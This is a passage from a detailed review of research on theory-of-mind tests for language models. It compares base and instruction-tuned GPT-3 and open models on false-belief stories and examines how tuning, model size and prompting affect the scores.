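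Trott and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's probabilities could account for people's answers. They first used a regression to predict each person's answer from GPT-3's log-odds for the same passage, along with the wording and order of the places. They then added whether Sean saw the move, which should not have improved the prediction if the log-odds already captured everything about Sean's knowledge that influences people. It improved the prediction considerably (χ² = 30.4, p < 0.001), which indicates that people made more use of that information than GPT-3 did.

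The researchers concluded that exposure to language can explain some, but not all, of humans' sensitivity to false beliefs. In a summary for the Cognitive Science Society, they limited this conclusion to the language statistics GPT-3 had learned, since another model might extract more from the same text. Even the partial explanation relies on a model that, by the paper's estimates, learned from more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of ten.

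The choice of text-davinci-002 causes a further difficulty. Jones and colleagues, who used it for the same purpose, explain that they avoided models trained with RLHF because human feedback is a source of information beyond language. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which also uses human ratings. Its score therefore does not measure what a model can learn from ordinary text alone, and the base models are a better guide to that.

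### Size, tuning and the missing base model

In a follow-up analysis, Trott and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes, each in a base version and a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They scored the words the models generated. The sizes are EleutherAI's estimates, and the paper gives exact scores for only two models.

| Model | Estimated parameters | Built on | Training after pretraining | Correct answers |
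|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | nothing earlier | none | no better than chance |
| text-ada-001 | 350 million | ada, judging by the name | instruction tuning, method unclear | lowest of all the models |
| davinci | 175 billion | nothing earlier | none | 60.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 175 billion, if it is as large as davinci | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | 73.4% |

The other models appear only as points on a chart. The tuning method for text-ada-001 is unclear because OpenAI's index listed the babbage, curie and davinci versions under FeedME but not the ada version.

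Model size clearly affects accuracy. From ada to davinci, the estimated number of parameters grows 500-fold and accuracy rises by about ten points, assuming chance means getting half the passages right. Part of that rise could come from the test format, since a small model may generate an answer that names neither place, which counts as wrong. Tuning did not help the smallest model, whose tuned version, text-ada-001, scored lowest of all.

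The step from davinci to text-davinci-002 is larger, at 13 points, and size cannot explain it if the two models are equally large. Trott and colleagues nevertheless cite text-davinci-002's lead over smaller models as a sign that performance grows with scale. They also present it as the tuned version of davinci, which would make the 13 points an effect of instruction tuning. But text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002, not from davinci. The gain is therefore the sum of two unknown parts:

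73.4 − 60.4 = (score of code-davinci-002 − 60.4) + (73.4 − score of code-davinci-002).

The first part is the effect of the new base model, and the second is the effect of FeedME. If code-davinci-002 would have scored 73 percent, nearly all of the gain came from pretraining, but if it would have scored 60 percent, all of the gain came from tuning. A score for text-davinci-001, the FeedME version of davinci, would also have helped, but the printed results include neither model's score.

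So the study gives stronger evidence for size as a cause than for tuning, even though the step that includes tuning brought the larger gain. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) also found stronger evidence for size in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, where they repeated the test on 41 open models with known training. Size predicted accuracy in those models, and instruction tuning did not.

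The 13-point figure, which corresponds to 25 of the 192 passages, is also uncertain. If the passages were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 4 to 22 points. The true interval is probably wider because the passages are variations on only twelve scenarios.

### What the first version adds

The 2022 version of the paper reported 61 percent accuracy for a model labeled "GPT-3 Davinci", while the final 2023 version reported 74.5 percent for text-davinci-002. The researchers compared probabilities the same way both times. The older name and the close match with davinci's 60.4 percent suggest that the 2022 result came from the base model.

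If so, a failure to name one of the two places cannot explain why davinci scored lower than text-davinci-002. A base model can lose points simply because it does not respond in the expected format, but davinci scored about the same whether it had to produce the word itself or the researchers only compared two probabilities. It trailed text-davinci-002 by about 13 points either way.

The first version also reports that the wording of the final sentence had a strong effect. After "Sean thinks the book is in the", the model leaned towards the start location, and after "Sean goes to get the book from the", it leaned towards the end location. Changing "thinks" to "goes to get" lowered the log-odds of the start location by 2.9, dividing the odds by about 18. Trott and colleagues suggest that the model had learned this from ordinary text, where writers tend to state a belief explicitly when it is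 false.

Kosinski had the same worry about the words "she believes". This bias raises a model's score on the direct prompts when the battery contains only false-belief stories. Including true-belief passages cancels the gain, because the bias lowers the model's score on those.

In the first version, whether Sean saw the move affected the model's answer less after "goes to get" than after "thinks", but with text-davinci-002 the effect was larger after "goes to get". The newer model therefore seems to have improved most at predicting what a character will do, where the wording doesn't hint that the character may be mistaken. This again assumes that the first version tested davinci, and it doesn't show whether the new base model or FeedME made the difference.

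### One model, three very different scores

Text-davinci-002 scored 74.5 percent on the 192 passages. It solved 70 percent of the tasks in the first version of Kosinski's study and 5 percent in the last. These scores are not directly comparable because the three tests count success very differently.

| Test | What counts as a success | True-belief stories | Expected score from guessing between the two words | text-davinci-002 |
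|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 passages | one correct answer | half of the passages | 50% | 74.5% |
| Forty tasks, February 2023 | six correct answers out of six | none | 1.6% | 70% |
| Forty tasks, final version | sixteen correct answers out of sixteen | six of the eight scenarios in each task | 0.002% | 5% |

The highest score, 74.5 percent, and the lowest, 5 percent, are compatible. Each task in Kosinski's final battery has eight belief prompts. If a model answered each one correctly 74.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, and never got the facts wrong, it would solve 0.745⁸ of the tasks, or about 9 percent. If it were also only 74.5 percent accurate on each of the eight fact prompts, it would solve 0.745¹⁶, or about 1 percent. The observed 5 percent lies between these two figures.

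Text-davinci-002's 70 percent is harder to reconcile. Each task in the first battery had four belief prompts, so a model with 74.5 percent accuracy on every prompt should have solved only about 31 percent of the tasks (0.745⁴). Either Kosinski's early stories were easier, for instance because they stated that Sam could not see into the bag, or the model was much better at false beliefs than at true ones.

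An uneven split of this kind would fit all three results. If text-davinci-002 answered 92 percent of false-belief prompts and 57 percent of true-belief prompts correctly, it would average 74.5 percent over equal numbers of each. It would solve about 72 percent of the tasks in the first battery (0.92⁴). In the final battery, where each task has two false-belief prompts and six true-belief prompts, it would solve about 3 percent (0.92² × 0.57⁶). If the two rates were swapped, it would solve only about 11 percent of the tasks in the first battery.

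These percentages are hypothetical, and Kosinski's batteries also include unexpected contents tasks, which the 192 passages do not. Still, the example shows that a model could come close to Kosinski's early 70 percent while doing little better than chance whenever a character's belief was correct. Trott and colleagues put their data online, so readers should be able to check how text-davinci-002's errors were divided between the two kinds of passage.

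The scoring method also affects how large the improvement across the series appears. Accuracy on single passages rose from 60.4 percent for davinci to 73.4 percent for text-davinci-002, a relative gain of about a fifth. If success required four correct answers in a row, the same models would score about 13 and 29 percent, and the newer one would seem more than twice as good.

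## Van Duijn and colleagues: base and instruction-tuned models against children

Trott and colleagues could not tell whether text-davinci-002 outperformed davinci because of instruction tuning or because of its new base model. The strongest early case for tuning came from Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023). In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, they tested 11 models and 73 children aged 7 to 10 on false-belief stories, non-literal language and questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Averaged over all the tests, only instruction-tuned models reached the children's level. The researchers suggested that tuning rewards cooperative communication, which depends on taking another person's perspective. But the study included only one matched pair of base and instruction-tuned models, and three of its four base models beat the children on the simplest false-belief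 story.

### The models

| Model | Type | Parameters | Closest relative in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | base | 7 billion | Falcon-Instruct |
| LLaMA | base | 30 billion | none |
| davinci | base | 175 billion | text-davinci-003, which has a later base |
| BLOOM | base | 176 billion | none |
| Falcon-Instruct | tuned | 7 billion | Falcon |
| Flan-T5 | tuned | 11 billion | none |
| text-davinci-003 | tuned | 175 billion | gpt-3.5-turbo |
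| gpt-3.5-turbo | tuned | 175 billion | text-davinci-003 |
| PaLM 2 | tuned | 175 to 340 billion | PaLM 2-chat |
| PaLM 2-chat | tuned | 175 to 340 billion | PaLM 2 |
| GPT-4 | tuned | more than 340 billion | none known |

The sizes of GPT-4 and Google's two PaLM 2 models are outside estimates, because the developers did not disclose them. The largest models are all instruction-tuned, so any advantage of tuned models could be partly due to their size.

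### Four tests and how the researchers scored them

The 37 younger children, aged 7 and 8, took two Sally–Anne tests and the Strange Stories test. The 36 older children, aged 9 and 10, took the Imposing Memory test. The models took all four tests.

The first-order Sally–Anne test is the usual unexpected transfer task, followed by the question "Why?". In the second-order version, an ice-cream man is standing by a fountain when Anne goes home for her wallet. He tells Sally that he is moving to the swings. He then meets Anne on her way and tells her too, without Sally knowing. The question is where Sally thinks Anne went to buy ice cream, and the correct answer is the fountain.

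Strange Stories describes seven social situations of increasing difficulty, from a lie to a double bluff. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas unwraps a pile of books and says she is happy with them. The respondent has to say whether this is true and why she said it. Imposing Memory consists of two longer stories and 22 true-or-false questions. Twelve questions are about facts and ten are about mental states, some deeply nested, such as whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where the shop was.

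To guard against memorised answers, the researchers gave the models the Sally–Anne tests and Strange Stories in three versions, each further from the original. The first was the original text, which the models had probably seen in training. The second changed only details such as names and objects, much as Kosinski had done. The third was a new story that kept only the phenomenon being tested, such as irony or a second-order false belief. The researchers did not vary the Imposing Memory test because the version they used had never been published.

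A correct answer to a Sally–Anne or Strange Stories question earned one point, and two raters agreed on a score from zero to two for the explanation. The researchers divided the total by three, so a respondent who always answered correctly but never explained why would score 0.33.

The children averaged 0.45 on the first-order Sally–Anne test and 0.225 on the second-order one, so a model could beat them with a fairly low score. The children's scores were low for their age. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that 86 percent of children aged 6 to 9 pointed to the right place in Wimmer and Perner's original experiment. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to the explanations they asked for and to the effort of reading a story on a screen and typing a reply.

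### Results for the GPT models

The paper shows the models' scores in charts and describes them relative to the children's.

| Test | Children | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sally–Anne | 0.45 | above the children | low | well above the children | well above the children |
| Second-order Sally–Anne | 0.225 | at or below the children | low | above the children on average, below on the new story | above the children on average, below on the new story |
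| Strange Stories | falls as the stories get harder | below the children on most stories, above on the hardest | near the children on the first story, well above later | near the children on the first story, well above later | almost perfect |
| Imposing Memory | above 0.85 on facts at most levels, lower on nested mental states | below the children | below the children | lowest of the tuned models | above the children at the harder levels |

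Only GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo and PaLM 2-chat performed at or above the children's level overall, according to *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025), a thesis that includes the study. Text-davinci-003 did not, although OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, so tuning alone was evidently not enough to reach that level.

Text-davinci-003 also did worse than davinci on the first-order Sally–Anne test, the opposite of what we would expect if tuning helped. It had solved about 90 percent of the tasks in Kosinski's early versions. Van Duijn and colleagues think it did worse in their study probably because they asked it open questions, while Kosinski had used unfinished sentences, the format they gave davinci. If they are right, the prompt format can matter enough to put a base model ahead of a tuned one. In *Theory of Mind* (2023), van Duijn, de Valk and colleagues had earlier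 compared models with children aged 5 to 12. Text-davinci-003 did quite well overall in that study, but its answers to the harder questions depended heavily on how the researchers presented the information.

### Simple and higher-order stories

The gap between base and tuned models varies from test to test. On first-order stories, the base models LLaMA, BLOOM and davinci beat the children, as did four of the tuned models. On second-order stories, the base models fell to the children's level or below, but so did most of the tuned ones, including both versions of PaLM 2. Only gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 stayed above the children, and both fell well below them when the familiar plot was replaced with an entirely new story.

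The large tuned models were most reliably ahead on Strange Stories, where their scores hardly fell even on new stories. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models can learn from the many examples of irony, jokes and misunderstandings in books and online forums. The Sally–Anne tests depend more on working out what people can see and do, which models have less opportunity to learn from text.

Even most of the tuned models scored below the children on Imposing Memory. GPT-4 was the main exception, and the much smaller Flan-T5 rose to the children's level on the most deeply nested questions. BLOOM and davinci also improved as the nesting got deeper, though scores should have fallen if nesting were the main difficulty. The ten questions about mental states cover five levels, with only about two per level, so a single lucky answer can change the pattern.

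The Sally–Anne results are also based on few stories. If each distance from the original had one story, as the description implies, each model's first-order and second-order scores come from three stories each.

### The cooperative-communication explanation

Van Duijn and colleagues explain the advantage of the tuned models as follows:

1. Models learn most of their abilities during pretraining, as Ye and colleagues and others had found. A base model is therefore essentially complete.
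2. Instruction tuning, even in small amounts, teaches the model to reply in the desired form and to apply what it already knows appropriately.
3. Human communication is cooperative. It requires people to be able and willing to coordinate their thoughts with someone else's. Other people reward children for doing this as they grow up, and exclude those who do not.
4. Instruction tuning similarly rewards a model for cooperating with the user and penalises it for failing to.
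5. This may strengthen the model's capacity to coordinate with another person's perspective, which theory-of-mind tests also require.

The first two steps describe tuning as bringing out knowledge the base model already has, while the last describes it as strengthening a capacity. If tuning only brings out existing knowledge, a base model should do as well as its tuned version once the prompt makes the task clear, but if tuning strengthens perspective-taking, some of the gap should remain whatever the prompt.

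The move from the fourth step to the fifth is the weakest part of the argument. In training, a model has to work out what a user wants from a reply, but a false-belief story is about a character outside the conversation. Learning that users prefer short, relevant answers does not obviously help a model remember that Sally last saw the ball in the box. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* cites a formal version of the parallel that has the same problem. In that 2023 analysis, Nguyen treats a language model as a speaker that tries to communicate well with limited computing capacity, and RLHF as approximate inference applied to that speaker. This connects RLHF to communication with a listener but leaves open how it affects reasoning about the beliefs of a character in a story.

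The results for gpt-3.5-turbo only partly fit the explanation. It did well on Strange Stories, which ask why a speaker says something untrue, but was the worst of the tuned models on Imposing Memory. If tuning had strengthened a single general capacity for perspective-taking, both scores should have improved. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that psychologists disagree about whether understanding non-literal language and theory of mind are closely linked even in people. They suggest examining which of these abilities occur together in models.

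Flan-T5 poses another problem. Google tuned it on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, without rewards from human raters, so a reward for cooperating with a user cannot explain why it outperformed both of the far larger PaLM 2 models on the harder Strange Stories.

### One matched pair

Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out that Falcon and Falcon-Instruct are the study's only controlled comparison of a base model with its tuned version. No two of the OpenAI models form a matched pair, and the study includes no counterpart for LLaMA, BLOOM or Flan-T5. Testing BLOOMz, the tuned version of BLOOM, would have added a second matched pair at a much larger size.

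The results for the Falcon pair are mixed. Falcon-Instruct beat the children on at least one of the Strange Stories, which Falcon never did. But Falcon-Instruct failed every second-order Sally–Anne question, while Falcon apparently did not fall below the children's level on the new story, where even GPT-4 did. Both models are small and neither did well overall, so their results are weak evidence of what tuning does for a model the size of davinci.

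### Failing the task or failing to answer

The researchers had to adapt the children's questions for the base models. For the Sally–Anne tests and Strange Stories, they used unfinished sentences, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". For Imposing Memory, they added two unrelated examples that showed the desired form of answer.

The researchers also helped the base models with the "Why?" question on the Sally–Anne tests. A tuned model had to explain its own answer, right or wrong, but the base models' replies strayed from the question so often that the researchers inserted the correct answer for them to explain. A base model could therefore name the wrong place, give a perfect explanation of the right one and still score 0.67, well above the children's 0.45. The base models' success on the first-order story may be partly due to this help, though they still scored below the children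 on average.

On Imposing Memory, the two examples led the base models to begin nearly all their replies with "correct" or "incorrect", so most of their wrong answers were in the right form. Van Duijn and colleagues suspect that the length of the stories contributed to these failures. For Strange Stories, they think the base models may have had relevant knowledge that the format did not bring out. The models that struggled with closed questions also struggled with open ones, so having to explain an answer does not account for the gap.

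Using the same format for every model avoids these differences but can instead be unfair to the tuned models. Trott and colleagues gave unfinished sentences to all 41 models in their 2026 study and found no benefit from tuning. They acknowledge that this format may have put the tuned models at a disadvantage, since developers train them to respond to explicit requests.

### Later tests of the explanation

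*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a larger gap on second-order stories. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 9 percent of the questions correctly and the tuned version 94 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The two versions are the same size, unlike the models in most of the 2023 study's comparisons. The base model scored too far below chance to have been answering at random. Base models of up to 32 billion parameters reported an object's true colour instead of the colour a character would attribute to it.

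One of the main things instruction tuning does is teach a model to answer the question it is given, so it could fix a problem with format, although the researchers argue that it would not. Base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach the maximum score when the prompt laid out the task explicitly, which suggests that tuning mainly brought out an ability they already had. Tuned models well below 7 billion parameters failed, as would be expected if tuning needs a capable base model.

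Kouwenhoven and colleagues, a group that includes two of the 2023 study's authors, tested the cooperative explanation. They gave 17 open models Trott and colleagues' 192 passages and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places, so base and tuned models were tested in the same format. Instruction tuning raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.33, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.07 to 0.57. This multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 58.

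This supports a modest benefit from tuning but does not show that cooperation is the reason, since any explanation on which tuning helps would predict an increase. The tuned models also differed in their training. One had only supervised fine-tuning, while others also had training on human preferences or reinforcement learning. A better test would start from one base model and compare a version that imitates good replies with a version that also learns from ratings of its replies. If the cooperative explanation is right, the second version should score higher.

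Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two families of open models through training. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, helped most on false-belief stories whose final sentence did not mention what the character thinks. Rivière and Jones consider these stories the best test of reasoning about minds because they lack the hint that the word "thinks" can give. But they found that the models first performed above chance late in pretraining, before any tuning. A reward for cooperation could therefore have strengthened the ability in these models, but not created it.

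## What examples and step-by-step prompts added in each GPT-3 model

If instruction tuning mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, a more helpful prompt might do the same. Two groups tested this on GPT-3 models. With solved examples in the prompt, the base model davinci still scored close to chance on questions about what characters believe. Examples with written-out reasoning helped text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, but not text-davinci-002. RLHF may therefore have changed how well models use a prompt, although the evidence for this comes from 16 short stories and includes no base model.

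A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved questions before it. In a chain-of-thought example, the solution includes the reasoning as well as the answer. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters.

### Solved examples for the base model

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, tested the base models ada, curie and davinci on two sets of questions. One set, SocialIQa, has 1,954 questions about everyday situations, each with three possible answers. In one, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the question is what Tracey will want to do next. Davinci chose "save up for a vacation", which fits Aubrey. The right answer was that Tracey would show her appreciation.

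The other set was ToMi, the computer-generated stories about moved objects that Shapira and colleagues later used. It had 519 questions about where an object is or was, and 1,342 about where a character will look for it or thinks someone else will look. Each question had two possible answers.

The researchers put up to 35 solved questions before each SocialIQa question and 2 to 24 before each ToMi question, always of the same type. These examples gave answers without reasoning. The researchers took the answer the model gave the highest probability, so the model did not have to write a reply in any particular form.

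| Questions | Examples in the prompt | davinci | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa | 10 | about 54% | slightly lower |
| SocialIQa | 35 | 55% | slightly lower |
| ToMi, facts | 2 to 24 | 90–100% | curie almost perfect, ada much worse |
| ToMi, beliefs | 2 to 24 | 55–60% | never above 55% |

Without examples, davinci correctly answered 45 percent of a sample of 400 SocialIQa questions. Adding examples raised its score by about ten points, and nearly all of that gain came from the first ten. People still scored more than 30 points higher than davinci did with examples. On ToMi, using more than four examples made little difference.

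Without examples, davinci did no better than guessing on ToMi as a whole, but with two examples it got at least 90 percent of the fact questions right. It could evidently learn from a prompt what kind of answer the researchers wanted. This was easy for the fact questions, because every example before a question about an object's present location had the object's last location as its answer, and davinci only had to continue the pattern. For the belief questions, half of the examples involved true beliefs and half false ones, so davinci had to track who was in the room when the object moved.

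Davinci's best score on belief questions was 60 percent, just above the 58 percent that a model would score by always naming the object's final location, whatever the characters believed. That location is the right answer whenever the character's belief is true, as it is in 778 of the 1,342 belief questions. Davinci's accuracy on true beliefs peaked at four examples and then fell, while its accuracy on false beliefs fell and then rose. Sap and colleagues attribute the peak to a tendency to name the place mentioned most recently. A few examples seem to have changed which place davinci tended to name without teaching it to follow what the characters knew.

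*ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) summarises the result as 55 to 60 percent accuracy even after few-shot fine-tuning. But that range covers only the belief questions, and the examples were given only in the prompt, without any fine-tuning.

### The same questions for tuned models

In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added results for newer models, this time without examples. They scored SocialIQa in two ways. The first, which they had used before, compared the probabilities of the three answers. The second listed the answers as A, B and C and had the model answer with a letter. OpenAI's interface for gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 allowed only the second method. Random guessing would get 33 percent right.

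| Model | Comparing probabilities | Writing a letter |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 45% | no better than guessing |
| text-davinci-002 | 53% | no better than guessing |
| text-davinci-003 | 55% | 60% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | not possible | 67% |
| GPT-4 | not possible | 79% |

Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were only two points apart when the researchers compared probabilities, so they had probably learned a similar amount about these situations. But only text-davinci-003 could use what it had learned to answer by choosing a letter. This supports the idea that RLHF made existing knowledge easier to use, unless OpenAI had included more multiple-choice questions in the newer model's training data.

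Tuning and examples also had similar effects on SocialIQa. Text-davinci-002 scored 53 percent without examples, and base davinci scored 55 percent with them. In the 2022 experiments, an InstructGPT model did about as well as davinci. These results are consistent with tuning and examples both helping the model use what it had already learned, though text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model.

However, SocialIQa is a poor substitute for a false-belief task. Ma and colleagues object that questions of this kind do not require respondents to distinguish their own view from someone else's. GPT-4's score may also be too high, because OpenAI acknowledged that the model's training data contained part of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests that includes these SocialIQa questions.

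On ToMi, text-davinci-002 scored 17 points above davinci and text-davinci-003 scored 19 points above, but they improved only on questions about facts. The best score on belief questions was 60 percent, from gpt-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4 scored 59. Base davinci had already reached the same level with examples. On this test, neither examples nor tuning improved scores much on the questions that depend on theory of mind.

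### A worked prompt

The examples for davinci showed only answers. Shima Rahimi Moghaddam and Christopher Honey used examples that also showed the reasoning in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*. They adapted 16 stories from brain-imaging research, each with a yes-or-no question. Most of the questions are about a character's beliefs, though a few ask what someone will see or find on returning.

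Each model answered each story 20 times under four conditions. One prompt contained only the story and question. Another added the words "Let's think step by step". A third added two chain-of-thought examples, and the fullest version combined the examples with the phrase. Here is how the fullest prompt works for one of the stories:

1. The prompt opens with an instruction to read the scenario and answer the question.
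2. In the first example, Anne makes lasagna in a blue dish and leaves. Ian eats it and fills the dish with spaghetti. Does Anne think the dish contains spaghetti? After "Let's think step by step", the solution explains that Anne was not there for the change and does not know about it, so the answer is no.
3. In the next example, some girls leave ice cream in the freezer and go to sleep. The power fails and the ice cream melts. Do they believe it has melted when they get up? The solution explains that they do not know about the power cut, so the answer is again no.
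4. The test story follows. Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows them and later puts them under Sarah's bed. Does Sarah assume the shoes are under her dress when she gets ready?
5. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the model continues from there. A good continuation says that Sarah does not know her sister moved the shoes, and concludes that the answer is yes.

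For the human baseline, 125 people each had 18 seconds to read a story before the question appeared on a new screen. They answered 87 percent of the questions correctly.

### Scores in each condition

For ten of the sixteen results, the article's text gives either the exact score or a change from which it can be calculated. The other six appear in a chart, so the table describes them in words.

| Model | Question only | Step by step | Two worked examples | Examples and step by step |
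|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | about 68% | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| text-davinci-003 | 63% | above 63% | slightly better than step by step | 83% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 50% | 56% | 75% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 89% | slightly above 89% | 100% |

The three models trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4) improved with every kind of help in the prompt, but text-davinci-002 did not improve with any of them. With the most help, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 scored above the human average, and text-davinci-003 scored four points below it. Moghaddam and Honey advise against comparing the models directly with people, because the conditions differed in many ways.

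Gpt-3.5-turbo gained the most, but it had started low mainly because it often replied that the story did not contain enough information. The researchers counted such replies as wrong, though they accepted one that called Sarah's belief unclear, because it added that the answer depended on whether her sister had told her. Both worked examples end in a definite answer, so they may have helped gpt-3.5-turbo partly by showing that it should give one.

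Text-davinci-003 almost always gave a definite answer, so caution cannot explain its gain. Given only the question, it failed six of the sixteen stories on all 20 attempts and solved the other ten every time, for a score of 62.5 percent. One of the six is an ordinary unexpected transfer task. Alan moves Jenny's chocolate from the cupboard to the fridge while she is outside, and the model is asked whether Jenny expects to find it in the cupboard. The same model had solved 90 percent of Kosinski's tasks in March 2023, when it only had to finish a sentence. Its failure on the plain question is therefore weak evidence that it could not solve such a story in another form.

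The text-davinci-003 model also did not simply copy the last word of the examples. Both examples end in "no", but the correct answer is "yes" for five of the six stories it failed. Copying could have fixed only the sixth, which would explain at most about 6 of the 20 points.

The researchers also tried examples that had nothing to do with beliefs. Some were about pictures or maps made before a scene changed, and others about ordinary events, such as a woman taking her roommate's lunch by mistake. Both kinds raised the accuracy of text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 on the stories they had failed. Text-davinci-003 started at zero on its six stories, so its accuracy could not have fallen, but the result still counts against the idea that the model copied a rule about absent people.

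On eight further stories that required inference but no reasoning about beliefs, the prompts again helped text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo but not text-davinci-002. GPT-4 already had a perfect score without them. The prompts seem to have improved reasoning about short stories in general, which in turn improved answers about beliefs. It is less clear how much the written-out reasoning mattered, because no condition used examples with answers alone.

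### Did RLHF make the difference?

Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may have enabled the later models to use the prompts. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 offer the best comparison, since both descend from code-davinci-002. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, through FeedME, so the two models differ in the kind of tuning, and possibly in training data. Comparing them cannot show what tuning adds to a base model. Gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 differ from text-davinci-002 in still more ways.

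The contrast also depends on very few stories. Each of the 16 is worth 6.25 percentage points, so the gap of about 15 points between text-davinci-003 with the fullest prompt and text-davinci-002 amounts to two or three stories. Asking the same question 20 times shows how stable a model's answer is, but not whether the gap would persist on new stories. The article's significance tests have the same limitation because they treat each round of 16 answers as a separate participant's.

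Text-davinci-002 could use such prompts on other tasks. When Takeshi Kojima and colleagues introduced "Let's think step by step" in 2022, the phrase raised the model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent, so that gain did not require RLHF. On the stories, Moghaddam and Honey noticed that text-davinci-002 made more mistakes than gpt-3.5-turbo in linking one step to the next, and that it sometimes invented facts. It may have followed the instruction to reason but reasoned badly. If so, the later models did better because they reasoned better about everyday events, and either RLHF or better training data could have produced that improvement.

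Later research on prompting has had mixed results. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that examples generally seem to improve performance on theory-of-mind tasks. It also cites a 2024 study of ten models, including GPT-4, in which step-by-step prompts without examples did not improve results and could worsen them when a model lacked the necessary abilities.

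*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues) also describes chain-of-thought prompting as having had limited success with theory of mind. It bases a different prompting method on simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026) still uses "Let's think step by step" as a comparison for a new method, which supplies the opening words of the model's reply and needs no further training. The paper notes that fine-tuning models on theory-of-mind data often makes them generalise less well.

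### The missing base-model test

Sap and colleagues' 2022 claim that the models lack theory of mind was mainly about base davinci. Moghaddam and Honey regard their results as inconsistent with that claim, but they did not test that model. Davinci had received examples that gave answers without reasoning steps, on longer stories full of irrelevant movements. Van Duijn and colleagues had also given it two solved examples before the Imposing Memory questions, but only to show the form of the answer. Ma and colleagues wrote a step-by-step version of their false-belief questions but tried it only on text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

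None of these studies gave davinci worked reasoning about beliefs, so its 55 to 60 percent on ToMi does not show how well it could have done with that help. Testing code-davinci-002, the shared base of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, would have been more useful. If the base model had gained about as much from the worked examples as text-davinci-003 did, the ability to use them would have come from pretraining, and FeedME might even have suppressed it. If text-davinci-003 alone had gained, the evidence that RLHF produced this ability would be much stronger.

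## Open models with known training: base and tuned versions compared

The GPT-3 studies left out code-davinci-002, the base model that could have separated the effects of pretraining and tuning, and nobody outside OpenAI can run it now. Researchers have turned instead to open models, whose developers publish the parameters of both the base and tuned versions, and sometimes the training data.

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the effect of tuning. Trott and colleagues found no reliable effect on simple false-belief stories, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a modest benefit on the same stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports a rise from 9 to 94 percent on questions about nested beliefs. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, prompt formats and how the results were averaged.

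### Forty-one models on the 192 passages

In February 2026, Trott and colleagues gave their 2023 passages to 41 models from five families: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, EleutherAI's Pythia, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. Twenty were base models, including all the Pythia models, and 21 were tuned. As they had with text-davinci-002, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the start and end locations.

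In 14 of the 41 models, the log-odds changed reliably with what the character had seen, always in the right direction. The other 27 may also have responded, but too weakly to detect with only twelve scenarios and a strict correction for running 41 tests. The models' mean accuracy was 56.4 percent. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters tied for the best score, 74.5 percent. People had scored 82.7 percent.

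The researchers then used a regression to predict each model's accuracy from the logarithms of its parameter count and number of training tokens, and from whether it was instruction-tuned. Only parameter count had a reliable effect, with accuracy rising about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The three factors together explained 44 percent of the variation between models. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 still beat the 32-billion-parameter version.

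Tuning may still help, even though its measured effect was unreliable. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4 percent, which implies that the 20 base models averaged about 53. Part of this six-point gap is due to the Pythia models, which were trained on relatively little text and have no tuned versions, so they lower only the base average. The regression controls for size and training text, but it compares all tuned models with all base models rather than each tuned model with its own base, so differences between families can hide a small benefit. Comparing matched pairs would remove much of that noise.

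The researchers also tested seven larger models through a hosting service, including base and tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen. Their accuracy ranged from 57.8 percent to 73.4 percent, so none was more accurate than the much smaller OLMo 2.

### Asking tuned models a question

Unfinished sentences may put tuned models at a disadvantage, so Trott and colleagues retested the 21 tuned models in a format closer to their training. They put each passage inside the markup the model's developer uses for user messages and replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "Where does David think the wine is?" They started the model's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the" and compared the same two words as before.

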